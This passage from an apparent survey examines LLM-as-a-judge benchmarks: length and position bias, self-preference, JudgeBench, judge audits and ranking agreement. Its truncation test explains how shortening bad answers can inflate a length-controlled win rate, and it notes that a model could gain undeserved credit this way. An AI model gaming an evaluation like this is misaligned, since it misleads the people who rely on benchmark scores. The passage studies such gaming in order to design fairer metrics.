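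Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level.

### The truncation test

Because the regression gives credit for short answers, someone might cheat by shortening the bad ones. Dubois and colleagues tried this on a set of GPT-4 answers. They kept the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the first version of the correction raised it to 25.9%.

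In the doctored data, the model won when its answer was as long as the baseline's and lost when it was much shorter. A regression fitted to this data attributes the losses to length, so it predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were of normal length, even though the missing answers were bad.

The solution was regularization, a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression explain more of the losses through the model term. The doctored answers then scored 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate, while scores for models with undoctored answers hardly changed. A model that gives very short answers to questions that are too hard for it would probably get some undeserved credit in the same way.

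### Simpler corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The second column shows how many percentage points the truncation trick adds.

| Score | Gain from truncation | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

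The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for prompts on which the model wrote more than the baseline and one for prompts on which it wrote less. If a model wins 60% of 700 longer answers and 30% of 105 shorter ones, its balanced win rate is 45%. Each shorter answer counts almost seven times as much as a longer one, so the result can be unstable. Truncating answers is also a very effective way to raise the score, because a few good answers that are slightly longer than the baseline's can make up half of it.

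The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. It is the most robust to truncation and does reasonably well in other respects. But it is not a proper win rate, because swapping the model and the baseline does not necessarily turn 60% into 40%.

### Matching the lengths before judging

Hu and colleagues avoid the regression with a variant of the benchmark called AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the reference in the same length range.

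They used it to find out how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. Tulu 2 is a family of open models available with and without DPO training. DPO lengthened the answers of all three model sizes by 39% to 45%.

| Tulu 2 size | Gain from DPO on AlpacaEval | Gain from DPO on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 points (3.60 to 8.33) | 3.20 points (5.84 to 9.04) |
| 13B | 6.47 points (4.35 to 10.82) | 5.10 points (8.07 to 13.17) |
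| 70B | 8.33 points (7.34 to 15.67) | 6.96 points (10.94 to 17.90) |

DPO still helped when lengths were matched, with 68% to 84% of the gain in percentage points remaining. But percentage points are a poor unit near the bottom of the scale. When the results are converted into Bradley-Terry strengths, the remaining share is 53% for the 7B model, 56% for the 13B and 67% for the 70B, so length accounted for a third to a half of the apparent improvement.

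Length-matched references also have a weakness, because comparing two overlong answers can't show that both are longer than a user wants. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a tweet is offensive, which one model answered at great length. GPT-4 preferred the long answer to AlpacaEval's shorter reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was equally long, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed, but a user who wanted a quick verdict would still have to read several hundred words.

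### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human voters respond to length as well, so Chatbot Arena needs a correction too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how style control works there. The method adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is relative to the total for both answers:

(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

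Style control divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both 20-token gaps the same. Style control also uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each model.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. In an otherwise even match, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would have a 56% chance of winning. The coefficients for formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. After adjusting for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th place to 11th and Grok 2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

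When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers contain more lists, so the list term picked up part of the effect of length. The length term could pick up part of the effect of quality in the same way, since no term in the regression measures how complete or correct an answer is. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and better.

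Later rankings control for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adds loading time. Arena-Hard v2.0 lets researchers correct for length alone, without collecting new judgments. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this correction to compare a length-aware training method with training on quality alone, which had produced much longer answers. The corrected scores on creative writing were 48.3% and 46.2%, with overlapping intervals.

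### Does the correction remove quality too?

The corrections assume that the advantage of a longer answer isn't part of its quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a rare experiment on this, in which people compared outputs of different intended quality. The better output was also longer in 99.3% of the original pairs, so no regression could have separated the effect of length from that of quality. The researchers therefore generated new versions with the lengths reversed. People preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time in the reversed ones.

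These two figures give separate estimates for the effects of quality and length. In the original pairs, quality plus length put the excellent output's win rate 20.3 points above 50%. With the lengths reversed, quality minus length put it 6.3 points below. Quality alone was therefore worth 7.0 points and length 13.3, which implies a win rate of 57.0% at equal length. *JudgmentBench* warns against calling all 13.3 points bias, because the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and writing to a word count may have changed their quality.

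Hu and colleagues also had people compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers with reference answers. One set of GPT-4 Turbo's answers was concise, one was detailed, and one came from a prompt that asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers.

| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | People, ordinary references | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
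| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 56.0 |

The length-controlled win rate differs from human preferences by 7 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 5 for the raw win rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the controlled rate isn't meant to predict preferences between answers of unequal length. The last column is closer to what it estimates, and there it is off by only 5 to 7 points. But all three errors are in the same direction, with concise answers rated too high and longer ones too low, as one would expect if the correction discounts some useful content along with the padding. The size of this overcorrection remains uncertain, because the evidence is only three sets of answers from one model and the references differ.

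If the aim is to predict what people prefer, a judge's preference for longer answers is an error only to the extent that it exceeds people's. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the preference for longer responses was 17.3% among judges and 12.9% among people. Setting the length term to zero also removes the part of the preference that people share. This makes sense if people's preference for length is a weakness, as it may be when they rate answers with factual errors above answers that are too short.

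Correcting for length can affect which training data looks best. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on pairs labeled by GPT-4o scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2. Its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on pairs labeled with a simple rule, and the paper names the length correction as the likely cause of the low score. The benchmark may have undervalued better answers, or GPT-4o's labels may have mainly taught the model to write more.

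### How length bias varies by judge and task

Two studies seem to disagree about length bias in the same judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Its score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the correlation between length differences and verdicts on ordinary MT-Bench answers.

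| Judge | Soumik: preference for expanded answers | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be due to chance, since it amounts to a net difference of six verdicts across only 50 pairs. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences for longer answers are too large to be due to chance.

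Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges and concluded that the bias is now small, though they tested only one judge prompt. Both findings can be true, because content may decide the verdict when two answers differ in content, and length may matter only when little else separates them. Still, correlations so close to zero are odd, because even a fair judge should show some positive correlation. Complete answers tend to be longer, and Soumik's judges all preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in at least 88% of cases.

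Length bias can also favor shorter answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. The math results in *One Bias After Another* (2026) allow the same calculation for reward models. DeBERTa, an older model, scores +34 points, while four newer models score between −8 and −25, meaning they were more likely to pick the wrong answer when the correct one was longer.

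Formatting may now be a bigger problem than length. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with markdown formatting to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human raters chose it 57% of the time. AlpacaEval's correction has no term for formatting, although Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression could include one. A method that trains a model to use more headings and bullet points could therefore gain an advantage that the length-controlled win rate does not remove.

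The task matters as well. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 news articles. When judges chose between two summaries, they picked the longer one 74% of the time, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, with an average gap of about one word. So small a gap can hardly sway a judge, so some of the remaining preference probably reflects content.

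Translation leaves much less room for padding because the source text largely determines the length. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the raw and length-controlled win rates differed by only one or two points.

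## How reliable is the judge's verdict?

Much of the case for language models as judges rests on one experiment from 2023. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models to the MT-Bench questions, and had GPT-4 compare the same answers. When both judges named a winner on a first-turn question, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

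These percentages exclude ties, and GPT-4's ties include every pair on which it changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. This removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, and 34% of those between two people. With ties counted, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. On second-turn questions, the figures are 66% and 67%. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give about 33%.

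The first-turn figures don't show that GPT-4 judged better than people, because a judge can beat the human figure just by picking the answer most people prefer. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people picked at random then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4's judgments may have included points they had missed, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation.

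Judges and people can also have similar agreement rates yet struggle with different answers. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated. They estimated each summary's quality and each rater's strictness, then measured how far individual ratings deviated from what these estimates predicted. The quality estimates for people and models correlated at 0.37, but the deviations correlated at only 0.15. Models had more trouble with factual consistency and people with coherence. Using only expert raters and the larger models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for deviations stayed near zero.

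### Why close pairs matter most

GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly 100% of non-tied votes when one model was far better than the other, but on only about 70% when the two models were close in quality. The 85% average agreement includes easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. Papers on alignment methods compare much closer models, often trained from the same starting point on the same data.

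For a choice between two answers, 70% is only 20 points better than a coin toss. Some of the shortfall may not come from errors by the judge, because people probably also disagree more about close pairs. Zheng and colleagues don't report human agreement on close pairs separately.

On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the judge compares each trained model with the baseline, so the gap between two methods comes from the prompts on which their results differ. SimPO's lead of 4.4 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 equals about 35 of the 805 prompts. A judge that disagrees with people on 15% of prompts would disagree on about 120 of them. These errors mostly cancel out if they affect both models equally, but not if they favor one model's way of writing. A systematic bias can therefore distort a comparison more than a larger number of random mistakes.

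### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of the answers affects the verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on 24%. Claude v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75% of the pairs. The test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

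There are two common remedies for position bias. Arena-Hard judges every pair of responses in both orders, while AlpacaEval 2 picks an order at random for each prompt so that the bias averages out. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that using both orders worked better than random order for stronger judges.

Neither remedy recovers the information lost when the judge chooses by position. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer on 20% of prompts and judges the other 80% on content. A model that should win 60% of the time will win 58% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50), and one that should win 50% will still win 50%. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

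Using both orders can also lower a judge's measured accuracy without making its judgements worse. Soumik found that it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, a test in which one answer clearly follows the instruction better, and concluded that it discards correct verdicts. But a judge whose verdict on such a pair changes with the order is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single random order gives it credit for half of these pairs by luck. The lower accuracy is therefore a better measure of how well the judge can distinguish the answers. If ties count as errors, a flip rate of 22% would be enough to explain the 11-point drop for GPT-4o.

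Recent judges are much more consistent on ordinary pairs. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested 439 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their five judges from 2026, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. A judge may also change its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt again, so they subtract those changes. If 12% of verdicts change after a swap and 5% after a plain repetition, the bias is 7 percentage points.

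They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. All eight were sensitive to order, so a benchmark that switches to them to save money could become sensitive to order again.

Position still matters a great deal when the answers are similar. Zarei and colleagues had four judges choose between summaries of the same news articles, with no option to declare a tie. When the order was swapped, the judges picked the same position again on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a more one-sided pattern on another set of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever answer came second both times on 794 of them, and whichever came first both times on only one. Judges in 2023 mostly favored the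 first answer, so researchers can't assume that a new judge will favor the same position as earlier ones.

### Does a judge favor its own answers?

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so any preference for its own writing would lower every other model's win rate. Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether self-preference was real.

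A strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them, so more data alone would not show whether a judge favors its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures this bias by subtracting a trusted "gold" score from the judge's score for its own answer. If the judge gives its answer an 8.5 and the gold score is 8.0, the bias is 0.5. This estimate is only as reliable as the gold scores.

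*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at questions that the judge itself answered wrongly. It measures how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer and how often it votes for an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference. The comparison is needed because a judge that can't answer a question correctly may vote for a similar wrong answer from any model.

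Controls like these can make self-preference disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored their own selections and those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in its own favor, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for quality and removed two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, no positive self-preference remained. But the judges differed considerably, so some may still favor themselves even if the average judge does not.

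There is stronger evidence for a broader preference, in which judges favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies that still found this preference after adjusting for quality.

If a GPT judge compares two versions of Llama 3, any preference it has for GPT models should affect both about equally. That preference biases the comparison when one version has learned to write more like the judge, for example by training on data produced by a model related to the judge.

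### Hard factual pairs

Human votes are a poor standard for answers that people can't easily check. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. JudgeBench tests the second step with 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong.

Tan and colleagues took difficult questions with known answers from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time. For each of these, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, differences in style reveal little about which is correct.

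The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random each time scores about 25%. Claude 3 Haiku scored 33% because its verdicts were mostly inconsistent, not because it reliably preferred wrong answers.

GPT-4o got 50.9% with a simple prompt adapted from AlpacaFarm, which asks only for a preference. It got 56.6% with Arena-Hard's prompt, which has the judge answer the question first. o3-mini with high reasoning effort got the best score in the study, 80.9%.

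Judging was about as hard as solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them, close to its score as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. Models also have particular trouble recognizing their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's was 53.9%, only slightly below its score on the original set. A judge may therefore accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same error, even if it does not favor its own style.

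The best judges have since come close to solving JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues report these scores from spring 2026:

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% |

The later evaluation required only one verdict per pair, which is more lenient than the original study's rule and explains why GPT-4o scores ten points higher. This leniency should make little difference among the top-scoring models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on only 2% of pairs when the order within each pair was reversed.

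Alignment papers often use judges that rank lower on JudgeBench. Arena-Hard v2.0, for example, uses Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1. JudgeBench pairs are unusually hard to tell apart, so these judges will make fewer errors on typical answers. They are still likely to miss some of the subtle mistakes that separate two good models.

### An audit of 21 judges

The JudgeBench scores come from the largest audit of judges so far. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons with human votes, the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, in which one answer is marked as better. They compared each judge's verdicts with the labels, measured its bias by presenting the answers in both orders, and repeated the tests three to five times for 17 of the judges. They switched off or limited step-by-step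 reasoning in the models that use it, so those models might do better in normal use.

On MT-Bench, the judges matched 79% to 85% of non-tied human votes. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference between the percentages and the kappas to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because with two equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The kappas apparently include ties, which the percentages leave out. If chance agreement is about a third, as Norman and colleagues assume, the top kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement.

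GPT-4 achieved almost exactly the same result in 2023, with ties counted. Judges have clearly improved since then, but two people agree on only 63% to 67% of these MT-Bench comparisons, so a better judge has little room to score higher. MT-Bench votes are therefore no longer much use for choosing a judge.

The judges' rankings show the same problem. More than half of the judges moved by at least four places between tests. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench (the paper's summary gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its tables show 15). The 21 kappas span a range of only 0.14 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.60 on JudgeBench, so many of the MT-Bench ranks are close to arbitrary. However, Llama's weakness on hard pairs is real, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* used this model to judge Arena-Hard, where most prompts are technical.

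Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still be badly biased. In the table, repeat consistency is 1 if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. Position bias is how far one position's share of wins is from 50%. The last two columns show how often the verdict changed when the order of the answers changed.

| Judge | Repeat consistency (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench |
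|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 5.7 points | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 8.3 points | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.4 points | 9.5% | 12.1% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also the most biased, because it made the same order-dependent choices every time. It would look excellent in a paper that reported only repeat consistency. Kimi K2.5 changed 9.5% of its verdicts when the answer order was swapped, but its position bias was almost zero because flips toward the first and second answers canceled out. Some of those changes may be random, since Kimi was also less consistent on repeated prompts.

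Another simple check is to show a judge two identical answers, which should produce a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, did this with 102 answers, two judges and two prompts, and the judges never preferred either copy. When the answers differed, the same judges picked the better one 82% and 87% of the time with a neutral prompt, but only 59% and 79% with a stricter prompt. In a test of 485 items, a third judge did well enough overall to pass, but with the strict prompt it picked the right answer on only 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions. A judge with acceptable overall accuracy can therefore be weak at assessing the skill that an alignment method is supposed to improve.

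### What changes when a new judge takes over?

Benchmarks have to replace their judges when providers retire old models or better ones appear. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined two kinds of upgrade, to larger versions of the same model (from Qwen3 1.7B to 32B) and to newer releases (from MiniMax M2 to M2.7). The study tested these eight judges on LLMBar, on two sets of human preferences (PandaLM and a sample of Chatbot Arena votes), and on graded answers to technical questions.

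Of the 18 single-step judge upgrades tested, only two brought a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Both were the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, once on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46% to 62%, and once on Chatbot Arena votes. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before. On PandaLM, even moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 32B did not improve accuracy, which was 78% before and 77% after. Two additional judges, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, came first on LLMBar and on the Chatbot Arena votes, while MiniMax M2.7 came first on PandaLM.

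More accurate judges also had less position bias. On LLMBar, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses fell from 32% for the smallest Qwen model to between 12% and 15% for the MiniMax models. Lukassen and colleagues (2026) found almost no position bias in their judges, but they used different models and easier pairs.

The study covers only two model families, and Yang and colleagues warn that the MiniMax releases are not a controlled experiment. It does show that being newer or larger is not enough reason to switch to a different judge. If a model's score rises after a switch, the model may not have improved relative to its rivals. To compare old and new results, researchers have to run the new judge on the old answers too.

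### Circular verdicts and the choice of baseline

Ranking models by their win rates against one baseline assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Judges sometimes violate this, so the ranking can depend on the baseline even when the answers and the judge stay the same. Suppose that on some prompt the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If C is the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B looks better than A. If B is the baseline, A wins and C loses, so A looks best.

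Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles using AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Verdicts were circular on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B and Mistral 7B). They were circular on 8.5%, or about 68 prompts, when the models were similar in strength (Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and the March 2023 version of GPT-4).

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the share of cycles was 21% to 23% however far apart the models were. Tossing a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so this judge was barely distinguishing the answers. Xu and colleagues found that position bias explains some but not all of the cycles.

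They then compared 20 models with one another. When they averaged the verdicts from both orders, the overall win rates contained no cycles in which model A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A few cycles appeared when they used one random order per prompt, as AlpacaEval does. Even without complete cycles, the win rates were inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the ranking changed when they switched the baseline, for example between Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus.

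Their solution is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley-Terry model combines the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena only slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%, and it requires much more judging. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 would take 19 match-ups instead of one. They also propose a version that would need only five, by picking opponents of similar strength. If a paper compares only two methods, it is easier to have the judge compare their answers directly as well as with the baseline.

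Ties cause a related inconsistency. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B judge small sets of answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts, and 15.2% of the sets contained a contradiction. Most involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C, while A and C did not tie. This pattern can be rational, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. They reduced the share to 4.4% by adding up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across both orders of the answers, instead of using only the final labels.

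They found a similar loss of information in grades. When the same judge graded answers from 1 to 5, the grades conflicted with its direct comparisons for 23.3% of pairs. Often two answers got the same grade although the judge preferred one. For example, the judge might give one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both get a 4, but their expected grades are 4.4 and 3.6. Using a finer scale and expected grades reduced the conflicts to 14.9% of pairs. MT-Bench averages whole grades, so it loses this information.

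### Reference answers, rubrics and panels

Reference answers help most when a question has a definite solution. In the math test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 still accepted wrong answers in 6 of 20 cases when it solved the problem with the assistants' answers in view, compared with 3 of 20 when it had written its solution beforehand. It often copied the assistants' mistakes into its own solution. Arena-Hard's judge also sees the two models' answers before writing its own, so it may make the same error. Writing the solution separately prevents the copying, but it doesn't help if the judge can't solve the problem.

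The wording of the judge's instructions can affect its verdict even when it has a correct reference answer. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether answers to factual questions matched a reference. Its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for GPT-3.5, a much weaker model. They suspected that GPT-4 was relying too much on its own knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.73.

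Giving a judge a rubric does not make its scores stable. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) gave four judges rubrics from four benchmarks and changed the texts in ways that should not affect the score, such as paraphrasing them or adding blank lines. The judges were fairly reliable on two safety benchmarks that require a yes-or-no verdict, but much less reliable on student essays scored from 1 to 6. On the paraphrased essays, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score only 40% of the time.

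Many of the failures on essays were probably near misses, since the judges' scores were off by less than half a point on average. Each test had only 10 to 16 items, so one item changes a result by 6 to 10 percentage points. The results are weak evidence for using specific yes-or-no questions, like those in MultiChallenge, instead of general grades.

Verga and colleagues propose replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Their panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard's prompts, its scores correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.92, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4. But Haiku and GPT-3.5 each reached 0.88 alone, so most of the improvement came from dropping GPT-4 and the rest from combining judges.

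The panel of judges was more clearly useful against favoritism. On one set of factual questions, each model that also served as a judge scored itself more generously, relative to the human raters, than the other judges did. Averaging scores across judges from three model families reduces this effect. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 as the judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Chatbot Arena ranked that version fourth.

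Panels do much less to reduce ordinary mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, rising to 84% with five judges. But when Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same Qwen3 model, the errors had a correlation of at least 0.94. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

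A vote among judges will not remove a bias that most of them share, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik found in judges from three different companies.

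## What does agreement with human rankings prove?

Mistakes in individual verdicts can cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so a judge that often disagrees with people may still rank models correctly. The main argument for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard is that their rankings closely match Chatbot Arena's. But the models in those rankings mostly differ widely in ability, while a paper on an alignment method compares models that are nearly the same.

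### Four measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of models in two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two positions:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If a benchmark ranks five models correctly except that it swaps the top two, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 0.9. Swaps between neighbors lower the correlation very little in longer lists. With 20 models, a benchmark could swap first and second, third and fourth, and so on down the list, and still score 0.985.

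Spearman's correlation also does not account for uncertainty, so Li and colleagues added three measures. They resampled each benchmark's judgments 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for every model's score. One of the measures, separability, is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. On Arena-Hard, the interval for Claude 3 Opus (57.9 to 62.9) overlaps with that of Gemma 2 27B (55.4 to 59.9) but not with that of Claude 3 Sonnet (44.5 to 49.5). Separability uses no human data, so a benchmark could separate every pair of models and still rank every pair in the wrong order.

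Agreement with confidence gives each pair of models a score of 1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and agree on the order, −1 if both separate them and disagree, and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. Five models form ten pairs, so if both rankings separate the same eight pairs and agree on seven, the result is (7 − 1) / 10, or 60%. The published figures can't follow this definition exactly. MT-Bench separates only 22.6% of the pairs, so its score could be at most 22.6%, but the published score is 26.6%. Li and colleagues may have left out pairs that Chatbot Arena doesn't separate, which would raise the scores.

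The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. The resampled scores give a probability that one model is better than another, and the Brier score is the average squared distance between this probability and the truth according to Chatbot Arena. If the benchmark gives the better model a 90% probability, the squared distance is 0.01, and if it gives the worse model 90%, the squared distance is 0.81. A more cautious 60% gives 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and a benchmark that always gave 50% would score 0.25.

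### The published figures

Li and colleagues calculated these measures for 20 leading models, using Chatbot Arena's ranking for English prompts in April 2024. The last row follows from Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Measure | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
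| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with confidence | 26.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
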